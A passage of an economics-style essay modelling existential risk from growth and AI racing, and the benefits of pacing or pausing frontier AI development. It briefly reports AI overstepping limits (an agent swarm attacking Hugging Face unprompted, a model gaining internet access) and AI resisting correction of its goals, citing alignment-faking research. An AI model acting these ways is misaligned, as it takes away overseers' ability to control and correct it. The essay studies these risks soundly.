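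That gain comes entirely from spending less time at dangerous technology levels, an effect that occurs even without any policy. Once the planner is spending on safety, a longer acceleration can also lower the hazard at each level. Expecting faster growth in the years ahead makes the future more valuable, so the planner does more to protect it now.

The model can also be used to compare the effects of wealth and patience on the hazard. Late in the simulation, making everyone permanently 10 percent richer lowers the hazard at any given date by about 2 percent. Lowering the planner's discount rate by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8 percent, lowers it by about 8 percent. Wealth has the larger effect only if γ is above 3. Growth is therefore a rather weak way to increase safety if decision-makers can also be persuaded to care more about the future.

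### Paying for safety when the advances are dangerous

The same reasoning can apply to step risk. Without a policy response, acceleration raises cumulative step risk whenever ζ, which measures how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of progress, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that once the planner is already buying safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

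ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

When γ is 1.5 and β is 2, the limit rises from 1 to 5 because faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety.

If ζ is 2 and the speed of progress doubles, then with no change in policy the yearly hazard would quadruple and the risk from each new level of technology would double. The model's planner instead cuts consumption by 43 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts, so the yearly hazard rises by only a third and the risk from each new level falls by a third. A government unwilling to accept a cut close to that size could not rely on this result.

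The formula also assumes that a single safety measure protects against every dangerous project under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are running experiments. Protective equipment does not fit this assumption, because every laboratory needs its own. The wider limit on ζ also does not apply until the planner starts to buy safety, which in the simulation is 25 years from now. Until then, the limit is still 1.

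### Does technology or consumption cause the risk?

The philosopher David Thorstad examined the Kuznets curve because preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the time of perils is real and the risk later becomes very small. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, the expected future would be only four centuries long, and removing all the risk from the present century would add just one more.

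In *Summary*, an account of Thorstad's paper, Harris (2023) reports that Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but finds it unconvincing. Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of danger, but Thorstad replies that the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself. For example, the danger of bioterrorism grows with the ability to make and distribute biological materials, however much people consume.

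Holness-Tofts, in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, partly defends the original assumption, arguing that a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI and remain quite safe if it never built them. But Holness-Tofts also suggests trying a model in which the technology level matters directly, since a single unfriendly AI might do as much harm as many. The newer version includes the technology level, A, in the hazard formula, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this change answers Thorstad's criticism.

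The newer model answers the criticism about consumption, but Thorstad also doubts that more effort on safety would be enough. Better protection against asteroids, for instance, would require technology for deflecting them, which someone might use to direct one towards Earth. In the model, this doubt is about whether β is greater than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. If it is, the simulated hazard falls below 1 percent a century about 650 years after its peak. That is well within Thorstad's definition of a time of perils, which allows up to 50 centuries of high risk.

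### No single planner

The strongest doubt is about the assumption that a single planner sets safety policy for the whole world. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that this assumes away nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear arsenals, since nobody acting for all of humanity would want to fight a nuclear war, and would have used the SARS outbreak to prepare for COVID-19.

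In reality, even the largest country is a small fraction of the world, and politicians think about their own terms in office. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) similarly argues that markets and governments probably spend too little on preventing extinction, because the benefits go to the whole world and to later generations. Shulman added that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. If countries resolved these conflicts, they could have both low risk and high consumption, but more wealth would not help much otherwise.

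Shulman's objection combines two problems that have different effects on the curve. One is that each country ignores how its safety spending benefits others. Suppose five equal blocs set their own policies, and each counts only the loss of its own future. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the hazard would peak in about 80 years instead of 25, at 0.53 percent a year instead of 0.18. The chance of long-run survival would fall from 65 to about 25 percent, but the curve would still bend down, and growth would still help.

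The other problem is rivalry so strong that it stops people from spending more on safety as they get richer. If nobody ever bought safety, the simulated hazard would rise forever and catastrophe would be certain. The chance of catastrophe would reach 50 percent after about 130 years at 2 percent growth, or about 80 years at 4 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion depends on policy. They say growth speeds up safety efforts only to the extent that governments weigh consumption against survival correctly, or eventually will. In their view, slower growth can reduce cumulative state risk only if policy fails severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh this benefit of growth. They call for more research on how policy fails.

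Their appendix contains a sign that it may already be failing badly. It uses an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk of catastrophe over the next decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That is only 0.06 percent of the world's consumption over the decade, so the estimate implies that β is at least 87, rather than the simulation's 2. If that β held throughout and the simulation's other numbers stayed the same, the planner would have started spending on safety by 1949. Today the planner would be giving up about 3.5 percent of consumption, and the hazard would be a twentieth of the assumed 0.1 percent. Ord put actual spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million a year in 2020, or roughly 0.0001 percent of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate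 of the real sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the gap between it and 3.5 percent is very large.

In the model, growth makes the world safer because it leads the planner to severely restrict dangerous technology sooner. 2PM nevertheless concludes from the paper that growth "builds its own seatbelts" and that caution should not mean slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

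Snodin's *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, finds some common objections weak and some less common ones strong, and concludes that the paper should not change people's views much. The same seems true of the newer version. The newer version shows that a time of perils is possible without assuming unusual concern for the future, but it does not show that actual governments will behave as the planner does.

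### Rivals who share the hazard

The racing model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* replaces the planner with three competing AI companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

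In this model, delay can reduce the hazard because safety research continues in the meantime. The companies still hurry because finishing one month earlier would raise a company's expected payoff by 0.25 percent from getting the money sooner and by another 2.5 percent from being more likely to win the prize. A company that delays alone reduces only the third of the hazard that its own system creates, so it accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by all three companies would lower cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a rule that slows all three equally, no company's chance of winning falls, and a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify a month's delay.

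| Arrangement | Duration | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6 percent |

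The 75 percent risk comes from the AI Futures Project's example, and the model's strength of competition is set so that three companies race at the assumed speed. The table therefore illustrates how a race could produce such a risk, but does not measure the actual risk. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The difference in risk between racing and following the common rule is then smaller, but still large in proportion.

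Getting richer doesn't change the companies' choices in this model, because each choice depends on the prize's share of everything the company stands to lose. If the prize and everything else at stake became ten times as valuable, that share would stay the same. The model therefore lacks the mechanism behind the Kuznets curve, much as Shulman argued. Wealth could still matter if richer voters persuaded governments to impose a common rule.

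Restraint by a single company achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. More work on safety also helps, but the companies respond by racing faster. If all three had to use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall to 54 percent under racing and to 4 percent under a common rule.

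The paper applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development or impose penalties. In the model, the accord could make each system safer but would leave the incentive to race unchanged.

Other racing models support the emphasis on incentives, though they differ about when companies race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk depends on market structure, available resources and institutions as well as on technology. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a two-company model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which the companies can race forever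 if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Pacing becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. A sufficiently obvious danger might therefore restrain companies without a planner, but only if they can see what their rivals are doing.

### A peak in decades and a transition in months

Commenters on Aschenbrenner's forum post asked what one could learn about AI from a curve spanning centuries. One, riceissa, pointed out that faster growth appeared to raise extinction risk over the first hundred years, when people expect advanced AI. Another, Alex HT, replied that different parameters would compress the curve into decades, but agreed that if AI arrives before the hazard has fallen, the long-run benefits of faster growth may never materialise.

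The timing is even less favourable if the transition takes 18 months. A 75 percent risk over that period corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.92 a year, about 500 times the peak in the simulation. Rising wealth could do little to reduce the hazard in that time. Even if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, technology would advance by only 57 percent in 18 months. Late in the simulation, when V is near its ceiling, technology must advance 32-fold to halve the hazard, which would take more than 11 years at that growth rate.

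One suggestion in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* is that the case for speeding up may fail if AI makes the peak very high, and that it may then be better to flatten the curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety. The figures above support this. A ten-year leap today reduces cumulative hazard by 0.011, while the AI transition in the 75 percent example adds 1.39. If arriving ten years later let people reduce the hazard of that transition by even 1 percent, arriving later would be safer overall.

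Holness-Tofts questions whether slower growth would give safety researchers such an advantage. Rich donors have paid for much AI safety work, while ordinary consumer spending indirectly pays for more capable AI, so growth might favour safety. But capability research may be easier to divide among many people and computers, in which case faster growth would advance capabilities more than safety, even if both received extra money.

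Faced with a 75 percent risk over 18 months at today's income, and with β at 2, the planner in the simulation would give up about 90 percent of consumption for the whole period to bring the risk down to about 1 percent. By the model's standard, humanity is already rich enough to make an extreme effort. But nobody can make that choice for everyone, and spending may not make AI safe within months. The formula assumes that spending reduces the hazard immediately, but research on how to make AI safe takes time.

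## Hazards that fall as safety knowledge grows

When safety knowledge stays fixed, slower development reduces step risk only if ζ is above 1. If people learn how to make AI safer as time passes, slower development can leave them better prepared for each dangerous level, so slowing down can reduce total risk for any value of ζ. Whether slowing down does reduce total risk depends on what makes the knowledge grow.

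### Safety on its own clock

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of protection that improves at its own rate shows how strong this effect can be. The hazard rate is A(t)/(1 + t)², where A is the technology level and t is the number of years from now. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows as (1 + t)^k. The hazard then starts at 1 a year, a hundred times higher than in the earlier version of this example, and the cumulative hazard over all future years is

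∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k)

if k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, it is infinite.

| Growth of technology, k | Cumulative hazard | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37 percent |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 26 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13.5 percent |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 percent |
| 1.5 | Infinite | Zero |

Under pure state risk, a world that stops developing stays in danger forever, but in this model it has the best chance of survival, because protection keeps improving while technology stands still.

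Acceleration still shortens the time spent at each technology level, but it also brings the world there earlier, with less protection. With k at 0.5, technology reaches level 4 after 15 years, when the hazard is 0.016 a year. With k at 1.5, it reaches level 4 after 18 months, when the hazard is 0.63 a year. The faster world passes through that level 19 times as quickly but faces 40 times the hazard, so its risk there is about twice as high.

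### What makes safety knowledge grow

Suppose a new AI system would add 0.5 to the cumulative hazard if nobody knew how to make it safe. At the present pace, it arrives in four years, and by then people have learned enough to halve the hazard it adds. The next table shows the risk from this system if it takes eight years to arrive instead.

| What safety knowledge grows with | Risk if the system arrives in four years | Risk if it arrives in eight years |
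|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 22 percent | 12 percent |
| Research effort, at the same level every year | 22 percent | 12 percent |
| Research effort, halved by the slowdown | 22 percent | 22 percent |
| AI capability | 22 percent | 22 percent |

Laws, institutions and public debate may improve as years pass, whatever AI companies do. Technical research needs people and computing power, so a slowdown helps only if that research continues. If safety budgets come from AI revenue and shrink with it, the extra years may add no safety knowledge. And if researchers learn only by studying each new system, slower development delays both the lessons and the danger. In the last two rows, the slower world is worse off overall because it spends four more years exposed to the systems it already has.

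Safety knowledge probably depends on both research effort and the capability of the models available to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei considers today's models far more informative, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's burst of safety progress, which begins once a dangerous system exists, rests on a similar idea. On this view, extra time is more useful later, when there are more capable models to study.

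### A model with both capability and knowledge

Gan combines these elements in a model of the 18-month transition to which the 75 percent figure applies. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period, and the hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × (speed of F)] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of having a model of capability F in use for a month. k(F) is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress gives the step hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard for the current model and every later one.

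In the main scenario, a company that devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, and each addition cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning comes from models already in use and needs no dedicated computing power. The other half is proportional to the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Raising that share to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, and cutting it to zero halves the speed.

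Computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up research, so capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast. At full speed, capability covers the second half of its range in the last three of the 18 months, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those months. The hazard rate climbs from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, and a month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent risk.

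### When a month's pause is worthwhile

Suppose the company stops developing stronger models for a month, continues its safety research and then resumes where it left off. The pause adds no step hazard, but it does add the current model's state hazard, w.

The benefit is the knowledge gained, m. It multiplies every later hazard by e^(−m), which for a small m removes a fraction of about m. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the month's research saves about m × A. The pause therefore lowers total risk if

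m × A > w.

This resembles Binder's rule, under which the planner waits as long as safety improves faster than the background hazard accumulates. But in Gan's model, the hazard during the wait comes from AI itself.

The next table applies the test to the full-speed scenario, with the usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month's research | Added by a month's waiting | Net saving |
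|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A month's pause at the start avoids about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. From month 15.9 onward, a pause adds more hazard than it avoids, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. If the company moves its capability research computing into safety work during the pause, the hazard avoided at the start rises to 0.255 and pausing stays worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses everything to serve customers instead, pausing stays worthwhile only until month 14.8.

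An early pause could be worthwhile even if safety research were not very productive. The pause would roughly break even if a month's work removed only 0.2 percent of later hazard, instead of 8.3 percent. The case for pausing depends much more on the first model being nearly harmless compared with later ones. If the first model's state hazard were 0.12 a month instead of 0.002, there would be no gain.

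The late reversal depends on the choice, in Gan's main scenario, to stop counting hazard when capability reaches 1. If the final model remained dangerous afterwards, safety knowledge gained near the end would still reduce that hazard, and a late pause could be worthwhile.

### From 75 to 40 percent

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. A year of safety research adds 1.03 to safety knowledge, S, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.356. This reduces the cumulative hazard of development from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, bringing the total cumulative hazard to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

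Gan chose the monthly yield of 0.086 to make the answer come out at 40 percent, so the result is not evidence that a year's pause would have that effect. The target comes from the AI Futures Project, which guessed that strict regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the risk to about that level. The project was not describing a pause, but Gan treats the regulation as equivalent to a 12-month halt during which computing power also stops growing, and calls this a modelling assumption.

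If full-speed development still carried a 75 percent risk but safety research were half as productive, the same pause would leave a 57 percent risk. If research were a quarter as productive, the pause would leave a 67 percent risk. If researchers learned nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to 76 percent.

The formula also shows how much longer a pause would have to be to make the danger small. With the fitted yield and the usual safety effort, reducing the risk to 5 percent would take a pause of just under four years. Moving research computing into safety work would shorten this to about 19 months. With the usual effort, no initial pause could bring the risk below 2.7 percent, because the first model poses that much risk while researchers are still learning how to control it.

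Starting a pause later can be better if early lessons don't last. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the freed research computing goes to safety. When every month of research is equally productive and the knowledge keeps its value, the best time to start is immediately, and the pause leaves a 15 percent risk. A threefold rise in research productivity does not change the best date. But if half of what researchers learn from the first model also fails to carry over to the last one, the best start moves to month 9, though waiting only lowers the remaining risk from 30 percent to 27.

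### The proposals behind the scenario

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project replied with *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for domestic regulation. Gan took most of the scenario's numbers from that reply.

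The simplest proposal is a temporary halt to improving the most capable models, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Another would set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Because a regulator would find it hard to tell safety work from capability work, companies would have to publish the safety research. A company gains little from passing off capability work as safety research if its rivals can read the results. A third proposal would bar companies from using an AI model in their own research until about nine months after training it.

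In the long term, the group would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would enforce a cap of, say, 1 percent a month. A company could keep developing whenever it had strong evidence of safety. The group concedes that this cap is enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

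In an essay published the following month, Amodei cites two recent developments: AI's growing ability to build its successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being instructed to. He proposes that companies admit embedded outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, and says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

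### A monthly ceiling and a limit on delay

A monthly cap limits how fast risk accumulates, so the total also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. The AI Futures Project got its 1 percent cap by spreading a total risk of about 40 percent over three companies and 18 months. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months and every company stayed at the cap throughout, the total would be 59 percent.

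A government that fears foreign competition may also want to limit delay. Gan assumes that no stage of development may be delayed by more than 12 months, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In the scenario, the hazard ceiling is 0.049 a month for all three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each.

The company can meet both limits only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, using the final model would by itself create a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it by that factor takes 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety research at the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as the fitted value, it would need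 more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both limits.

Meeting both limits in practice requires somewhat more, because the company must also develop the model. Gan proposes that the company do only safety research for the first year. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original 18-month development path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This works if research productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. At that minimum, an 8 percent risk of catastrophe remains. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, and so lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator could be sure of the fitted productivity, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough, and the loss would be 4.1 percent.

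A company that simply slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling does much worse. The next table compares several rules, each set to cause at most a year's delay at the fitted productivity. In both columns, the risk at full speed is 75 percent.

| Rule | Risk at the fitted productivity | Risk at a quarter of that productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16 percent | 60 percent |
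| 12-month pause, with research computing moved to safety | 20 percent | 54 percent |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 46 percent | 68 percent |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65 percent | 95 percent |
| Only older models used for AI research | 68 percent | 87 percent |

The ceiling has no effect until month 13, and then it delays the company at the most dangerous levels of capability. When research is less productive, the company has to wait far longer to learn enough to continue. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it finishes 52 months late, and more than four years at a lower monthly hazard add up to more risk than 18 months at full speed.

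The AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues for slowing down late. Minimum shares add most of their extra time at low capability, but it expects that time to be more useful later, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment. Gan's results support this if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. If that productivity triples over the period and the ceiling is reset to cause a year's delay, the risk is 10 percent with the ceiling and 12 percent with minimum shares. The choice between slowing early and slowing late therefore depends largely on whether safety knowledge grows mainly with time or with capability.

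Rules that slow capability research also depend on progress in safety research. Without that progress, the minimum shares would raise the risk from 75 to 80 percent, and the rule on older models would raise it to 92 percent. Both would keep the world at each capability level for longer without making any level safer.

By November, writers at the AI Futures Project had turned against using risk assessments to set the current pace of development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge. The criticism also applies to the 40 percent figure, which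 was based on the assumption that this kind of regulation would work.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead that companies disclose how they use their computing power and limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI development by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to establish a more durable policy. In Gan's scenario, a year gained through minimum shares cuts the risk to 16 percent. Larsen and Dean therefore seem to expect much less from a year of safety research than the fitted productivity implies.

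### Short delays and pauses in training

The delays companies have offered so far are much shorter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in research on the next one. Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

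Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that applying the 60 to 90 day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. For comparison, a pause at the start of Gan's scenario would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if it lasted four months, and to 72 percent if it lasted four weeks. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably an international agreement.

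Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens Anthropic's plan to slowing to 85, and advises stopping the car instead. This comparison fits a hazard with a fixed threshold whose position nobody knows. A slower car still reaches the edge unless the driver uses the extra time to find out where it is.

The effect of a pause also depends on which work a company stops. In Lifland's model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this somewhat underestimates the effect. The delay is short because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and apply them when the run begins.

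OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August, Axios reported that the company was stopping some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Such pauses stop the step hazard of training stronger models, but the state hazard of models already in use remains unless the company also withdraws or restricts those models.

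How much danger remains during a pause depends on when it starts. In Gan's scenario, state hazard is half of the total at every moment of full-speed development. Halting development at the start leaves a hazard of only 0.002 a month, but halting in month 17 leaves 0.18, or a 17 percent risk for each month that the existing model stays in use without further safety progress. Eleven days of safety research, about the length of OpenAI's second pause, would remove 3 percent of the hazard at the fitted yield. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a company that catches a model doing something clearly misaligned should take it out of use and find a remedy, since slowing the development of later models would not deal with the one already running.

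### Computing power keeps growing

The pause test assumes that development resumes at its old pace. But companies may keep installing chips during a pause, which would let them move faster afterwards. If they do, a pause can reduce risk even when researchers learn nothing. In Gan's scenario without any safety learning, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard during the pause. It then subtracts 0.20 because the company crosses the later, more dangerous levels faster, and the total risk falls from 75 to 70 percent. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk.

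The benefit of a pause in Gan's model depends on ζ being 1. If ζ were above 1, the rush after the pause would add step risk and could cancel that benefit. Bostrom warns about this danger of a sudden leap.

Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to maintain between rival countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing AI capabilities while they continue safety research. At first, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, which would give the leader time to detect the violation and respond. As both countries install more chips, a secret project could move faster. Two years into the pause, catching up would take 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

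A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring, and at some point monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring, without that research, extends the agreement to 31.8 months. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on the growth of computing power.

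When one country acts alone, a rule that lowers the risk from its own companies can raise the risk for the world if a rival keeps racing. In Gan's two-country model, a monthly risk ceiling and a ban on using recent models for AI research both have this effect. They slow the leader late in the process, when its models are already very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up and become a second source of danger. Minimum shares for customers and safety research instead spread the delay over the whole period.

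## Whether catastrophe and safety are permanent

Most of the models above assume that the transition to advanced AI ends permanently in either a catastrophe that destroys the future or a safe world. If either state can end, the total risk changes, and the effect of slowing development can change too.

### Two ways out of the present

Suppose the world can leave its present dangerous state in two ways. Catastrophe from any cause arrives at rate λ (which so far stood only for the background hazard), and lasting safety arrives at rate μ (mu). In a short interval Δ, the chance of catastrophe is λΔ and the chance of reaching safety is μΔ. Whenever the world does leave, the probability that it leaves through catastrophe is therefore

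λ/(λ + μ).

This ratio is the same at every moment, so it is also the probability that catastrophe eventually happens. If λ is 2 percent a year and μ is 8 percent, the world stays in the dangerous state for ten years on average, and the eventual chance of catastrophe is 20 percent.

| Change | Average years in the dangerous state | Catastrophe within 10 years | Catastrophe eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
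| None | 10 | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| Both rates halved | 20 | 8 percent | 20 percent |
| Only λ halved | 11 | 7 percent | 11 percent |
| Only μ halved | 17 | 15 percent | 33 percent |

Halving the rates at which catastrophe and safety arrive doesn't change the eventual risk, although it would look like a success for the first ten years. Slowing down lowers the eventual risk only if it delays catastrophe proportionally more than it delays safety.

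Whether it does so depends on the source of each rate. If the world becomes safe only by advancing through further levels of technology, halving the pace halves μ. Under pure state risk, λ stays the same, so the eventual risk rises to 33 percent. Under step risk with ζ = 1, λ also halves, so the eventual risk does not change. With ζ = 2, λ falls to a quarter of its original value, and the eventual risk drops to 11 percent. If safety instead comes from research that continues at its old speed, the eventual risk drops to 11 percent with ζ = 1, because λ halves and μ stays the same.

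### A safe state that still carries some risk

Now suppose that "safety" leaves a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, roughly today's hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Catastrophe is then certain to happen eventually, on average 1,000 years after the world reaches safety.

Since the eventual probability of catastrophe is now 100 percent under every policy, life expectancy is a more useful comparison. With the original rates, it is 810 years, which is ten years in the dangerous state plus an 80 percent chance of a further 1,000. Halving both rates raises it only to 820 years, halving only λ raises it to 900, and halving only μ lowers it to 683. Halving only λ is still the best of these policies.

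The residual hazard matters less over shorter periods. It raises the risk of catastrophe over the next century to 27 percent, from 20 percent if safety were perfect. Over the next thousand years, the risk is 70 percent. For an evaluator who discounts at 2 percent a year, the residual hazard reduces the value of reaching safety by 4.8 percent. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, it reduces that value by half.

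If the residual hazard instead started at 0.1 percent and halved every 50 years, the eventual risk from today would be 26 percent. Safety can therefore be permanent in practice even if some danger always remains, as long as people or machines keep reducing it.

### Reasons to expect the danger to end

The usual argument for permanent safety is that the first successful AI will deal with the dangers that follow. Gan, following the AI Futures Project, counts no hazard after AI surpasses top human experts. One reason is that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. In Binder's model, a successful launch also ends every danger unrelated to AI.

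Growiec and Prettner assume zero hazard from AI only if the AI that takes over society's main decisions has the right goals and is corrigible, meaning that its goals can adapt when they prove mistaken. They give two reasons why good initial goals are not enough. People may learn that their original idea of a good outcome was wrong, especially after AI has transformed their lives. The AI may also modify itself or build a successor that interprets the same goals differently. They expect the AI to resist correction by default, because changing its goals would interfere with achieving its current ones. They cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who observed such resistance in Anthropic's model Claude.

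They also doubt that AI would necessarily lower other risks. It might design vaccines, enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets, but it might equally design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier. They think AI without assured alignment and corrigibility would probably reduce humanity's expected lifespan to decades. With natural dangers alone, it would be at least a few hundred thousand years.

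### A hazard that rises with growth

Growiec and Prettner distinguish several paths from an AI takeover to human extinction. An AI that gives no weight to human survival may cause extinction immediately. An AI that pursues an incomplete version of human welfare may seem harmless for years, until a new technology lets it produce what it values without something people need, such as fresh water. An AI might also stop working after people have come to depend on machines they can't maintain themselves.

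In another path the hazard builds up as a side effect of economic growth. The AI's goals became fixed before anyone recognised this danger, so the AI spends nothing on reducing it. A corrigible AI would respond, and Growiec and Prettner expect its hazard to follow a Kuznets curve instead. In one version of the uncorrected case, the hazard rate is

m = ε × ln C,

where C is consumption and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the danger. If C starts at 1 and grows at rate g, then ln C equals gt and the hazard rises in a straight line. The cumulative hazard after t years is εgt²/2, which has no limit, so extinction is certain. The expected lifespan is

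√(π/(2εg)).

If ε is 0.001, each doubling of consumption adds about 0.07 percentage points to the yearly hazard. Quadrupling growth from 10 to 40 percent halves the expected lifespan, from 125 years to 63.

As with any state risk, faster growth still reduces the total risk incurred before consumption reaches a given level. At 30 percent growth, consumption rises a thousandfold in 23 years, with an 8 percent risk. At 10 percent growth, the same rise takes 69 years, with a 21 percent risk. Faster growth shortens life expectancy only because the economy never stops at a safe level.

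Growiec and Prettner also ask how much of each kind of danger a planner would accept in return for 30 percent growth. In their preferred case, with a curvature of utility of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28 percent, or certain extinction at least 196 years later. If the hazard levels off, the planner would accept a long-run hazard of up to about 0.009 percent a year. If it rises without limit, the planner would refuse the trade unless ε were almost zero.

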